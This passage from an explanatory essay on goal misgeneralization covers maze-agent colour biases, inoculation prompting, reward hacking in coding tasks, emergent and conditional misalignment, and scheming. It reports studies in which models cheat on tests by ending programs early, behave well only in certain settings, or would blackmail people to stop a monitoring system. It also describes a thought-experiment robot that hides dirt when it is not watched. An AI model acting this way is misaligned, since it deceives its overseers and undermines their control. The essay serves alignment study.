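Finally, an agent may learn the right behaviour only for the kind of situation in which it was trained. Suppose every training room has a laboratory sign. A robot could scrub whenever it sees the sign and cover the dirt whenever it doesn't, and even a perfect inspector would give it full marks in training. The designers could expose this robot by putting the sign in only half the rooms. But deployment always differs from training in some way, if only because it happens later, and the robot's behaviour could depend on that difference instead. The training rewards are consistent with such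 a goal, which seems far-fetched because it is more complicated than keeping floors clean.

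## What decides the goal when training leaves it open?

When several goals fit the training equally well, inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent learns. Experiments in small mazes and with language models have begun to show what affects this. Claims about much more capable agents rest mostly on arguments, which reach conflicting conclusions.

### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to find a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which looks like a bias towards colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, which cut the time for a training run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes.

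The experimenters began with 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but still navigated competently. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others still went for the gem.

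The likely reason is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red or the green grid and earn the same reward. Against a black background, a green line doesn't appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will detect only the yellow gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents against a black background and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between these lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. Many agents were therefore probably following brightness in one grid, rather than yellowness or line shape, and chance decided which grid.

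In a further test, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which shows up in all three grids. Each then had to choose between 11 different pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Designers who repeated the training a hundred times would probably never see such an agent. (In a maze this simple, agents may not need any general idea of colour or shape, so larger systems could behave differently.)

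### Habits from earlier training

Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's maze agents more than colour did. This may be partly because none of the training objects had a colour split between two grids, as yellow is. The bias also varied with the object. An agent trained on red crosses mostly went for crosses afterwards, while one trained on red diamonds mostly went for red things. Crosses attracted the agents more than any other feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least.

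Most of their agents went through two stages of training, usually with a different object as the goal in each. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still liked blue objects and diamonds at the end, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

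Brown and Young describe this with a simple rule. Training on a goal g changes the value of any object or feature x by

(target − current value of g) × K(x, g) / K(g, g),

where K is a measure of similarity fitted to the agents' choices. We can use their fitted numbers to compare two agents whose last stage of training is identical. Suppose all values start at 0 and the target is 1.

| Training | Value of being red | Value of being a cross |
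|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both agents end up valuing a red cross at 1. But the second agent already values it at 0.42 before being rewarded for reaching one, mainly because the cross is red, so this agent has less to learn about crosses. If we offer both agents a choice between a red ring and a blue cross, they may well choose differently.

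These figures come from the rule, but they match the pattern that Brown and Young observed in the agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the rule also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance. These results call for caution because Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and a version of the rule that ignored the order of the stages predicted preferences almost as well. Earlier training clearly matters in these mazes, but the order of the stages usually matters less than it does in the table.

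### Frequent rewards, simplicity, speed and counting

Other proposed biases have less evidence. Langosco and colleagues, for example, suggested that their agent came to value keys partly because learners prefer goals they achieve often.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers indirect support. It discusses designers who deliberately reward intermediate steps, which can speed up learning because the rewards come more often. The agent may then circle its destination forever, collecting these rewards instead of finishing the task. Because the reward itself favours circling, the example doesn't show that an agent rewarded only for finishing would come to value the steps for their own sake.

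*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several more biases that might decide between fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges, the three families of motivation that could all behave equally well in training:

- **Simplicity.** A single general goal, such as getting reward, can produce good behaviour everywhere. It may take fewer of the network's parameters than a collection of special-purpose motivations, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers.
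- **Counting.** A great many long-term goals would lead an AI to seek reward as a means, so there are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers.
- **Speed.** An AI that simply wants reward can skip working out how reward serves some distant goal. A habit triggered by the situation is faster still, which favours kludges.
- **Disuse.** A schemer that never does anything in training except earn reward may gradually lose the machinery for its further goal and become a reward-seeker.

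The post lists these considerations without weighting them. Applying them also requires choices that nobody knows how to make. The number of possible schemers depends on how finely we divide up long-term goals, just as the cleaning robot's chance of having the right goal fell when we noticed that floors can be shiny. Simplicity is ambiguous too, because it can refer to the goal alone or to everything the network needs to pursue it. "Keep the floor clean" is a short instruction, but to follow it, the robot has to infer the state of the floor from its camera reading, which it gets directly.

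In current language models, habits from earlier training seem to matter a lot. According to the same post, many models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and what a model tries depends heavily on the human text it learned from first.

### Representing a goal and choosing it

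Causal knowledge might still help an agent represent the intended goal, even though it doesn't determine whether the agent pursues that goal. A robot can pursue a clean floor only if something inside it distinguishes clean floors from dirty ones. It can make this distinction if it represents the world in terms that match human concepts.

The yellow line shows what can happen otherwise. The designers thought in terms of colours and shapes, but many of the agents seem to have relied on brightness in one grid. Causal representation learning tries to close this kind of gap by finding variables in raw data that someone could change independently, such as an object's position and colour, instead of working with thousands of pixels.

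However, a better set of variables makes every goal defined on them available, including the wrong ones, as the four cleaning robots show.

Good representations would be more useful if designers could select one of them and make it the goal, as with the robot that scores its plans by the predicted state of the floor. To do this, designers must find the right part of the agent's model, which some alignment researchers call the pointers problem. It is hard because people often care about things they infer but never observe directly, such as whether there is dirt behind a cupboard. The agent may also divide the world differently from its designers. It might have one variable for visible dirt and another for bacteria, neither of which is quite what the designers mean by "clean". If the agent's model later improves, the variable they selected might change meaning or disappear.

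Language models seem better placed, because they learn from human text and so have concepts for most of what people want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that the intended motivation could have an early advantage if developers describe it clearly to the AI. Having the concept doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt the goal, for the same reason as with the robots. But there is now good evidence that concepts from earlier training affect how a model generalizes from later training. The evidence comes from experiments that change the instructions given during training while keeping the trained behaviour much the same.

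### Instructions given during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Nothing in the answers shows which of these the trainer wants. The model learned both, and used them when it later answered questions on other subjects.

They then repeated the training with the same answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every question. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The technique is called inoculation because it brings out a trait during training to suppress it later.

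Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. A model that already speaks Spanish when told to can fit the answers without changing how it behaves in general. It still has to change to produce the capitals, because nobody has told it to use them. In our terms, the instruction gives the data another explanation. The Spanish answers would otherwise be evidence of a model that speaks Spanish whether or not it is told to, but with the instruction they fit equally well with a model that does as it is told, which GPT-4.1 nearly was already.

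The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. In another experiment, the models learned to write code with security flaws that the user didn't ask for. This can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors greatly reduced the effect, but a very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

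A companion paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested the technique on cheating in coding tasks, using instructions such as "write code that passes the given test and fails on most other inputs". Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A similar argument supports using the technique in reinforcement learning. If training rewards cheating, a model that follows ordinary instructions loses reward, and training pushes it away from following them. If the instructions ask for cheating, the model can cheat while obeying them, so training should weaken its obedience less.

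Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, following an earlier study by Anthropic. They gave the model 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The prompt included hints on how to cheat. They added an instruction describing cheating as acceptable in one set of five training runs and left it out in another set of five.

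By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then scored the models on ten measures of misalignment, including whether they would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that had cheated without the instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36, well above models that had never learned to cheat. Models that had cheated with the instruction scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat.

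The reward was misspecified in all of these runs, so they are not examples of goal misgeneralization. But they show that the reward doesn't determine everything a model learns, because the scorer rewarded the same cheating with and without the instruction, and the models generalized from it differently. The result may not hold for every model, since Jose and Stastny mention that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

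Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same message as background knowledge. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses in their tests. The model then described cheating favorably, even when challenged, and expressed more approval of its own cheating. Yet after it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than every model not trained on the documents.

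Such documents can still influence a model. Another set of about 19,000 documents linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. A model trained on them gave such judgements much more often after it learned to cheat, while learning to cheat without the documents made no meaningful difference. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can remove an old one. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that cheating goes with bad character, and the new documents may even have strengthened that link.

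This weakens the hope that pretraining will supply the intended goal. The human concepts a model learns can help it understand what its designers want, but they also helped the model generalize from cheating on tests to blackmail. The model's description of its views also poorly predicted how further training would change it.

### Goals that depend on the setting

Inoculation may also hide the unwanted goal instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that included 90 that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as those examples. Inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this behaviour in nine of ten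 runs.

But when the experimenters put the instruction back, those nine models identified as Hitler nearly every time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. The models had learned to associate the behaviour with a certain kind of instruction, but training had not determined which features of the instruction mattered. The result depended a lot on the wording of the inoculation prompt. With a different prompt, the persona returned only after very similar instructions.

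The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in most reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, under an instruction to do so. When the model later received the same instruction with unrelated questions, about 12% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own falsehoods, compared with about 22% if it had trained on another model's. Instructions that only resembled the original did not cause misaligned answers in the model trained on its own falsehoods.

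Ordinary good behaviour in the training data can also hide a bad goal. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in a standard test. When the prompt requested answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 25%. The model resembles the robot that cleans properly only where it sees a laboratory sign. The robot's goal seemed far-fetched because it was more complicated than keeping floors clean. But a language model already behaves differently in many settings, so adding one more condition may be the smallest change that fits the data.

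### Leaving the goal open on purpose

Designers could build an agent that stays uncertain about its goal instead of hoping that training selects the right one. The agent would keep a list of goals that fit its training, act freely when the same action is best under all of them, and ask a person when the best action depends on the goal. The cleaning robot would never ask in a training room, because scrubbing is best under all four goals, but it might ask when it first saw a rug.

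Whether it does depends on its probabilities and how much asking lowers its score. Suppose it is unsure only whether its designers want a clean floor or a clean camera reading, and asking lowers its score by 0.05. We can then calculate the expected value of each option from the earlier scores.

| Probability that the designers want a clean floor | Scrub | Cover the dirt | Ask, then act on the answer |
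|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

In the first row the robot asks, and in the second it covers the dirt without asking. The 5% comes from the robot's inductive bias or its designers, and training rewards can't correct it. If that starting point is bad enough, the robot sees asking as a waste of time.

Designers could require the robot to ask about any conflict between possible goals, however unlikely. But with enough goals on the list, some pair will conflict over almost everything, and the robot will ask constantly. A short list keeps the questions manageable but may leave out the intended goal. The robot also has to care about the answer, which the noise robot does not. If a robot learns its behaviour by trial and error, asking and obeying become one more goal that training may or may not produce.

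A language model could answer such questions more cheaply than a person. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise the mouse in the maze:

1. They trained the mouse for 50 million steps with the cheese always somewhere near the upper right corner.
2. They showed GPT-4 recordings of the mouse and asked what might go wrong elsewhere. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.
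3. They ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of recordings.
4. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the last 25 million steps, back in the original mazes.

Nait El Barj and Sautory repeated this with ten sizes of region for the cheese. In seven cases, the mouse found displaced cheese more successfully than one trained only on the original reward. In the other three, it did no better. One of these was the smallest region, where the cheese was always in the corner. Even a perfect reward model couldn't help there, because going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same thing in those mazes. The improvements could also be partly luck, since the paper describes training only one mouse with the method and one without it in each setup.

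GPT-4 correctly recognized whether the mouse had reached the cheese in 77% of test cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It also tended to choose whichever recording came second, so the experimenters asked about each pair twice, in both orders. Even so, it was much better at judging the mouse's success than at solving the mazes itself, since it could solve only 10% of them.

The method also needs recordings from varied mazes. If designers can make such mazes and reward the mouse correctly in them, training it there directly is simpler. Nait El Barj and Sautory intend the method for cases where that isn't possible. But GPT-4 didn't have to work out the goal, because they told it in the prompt for its preferences that the goal was for the mouse to get to the cheese.
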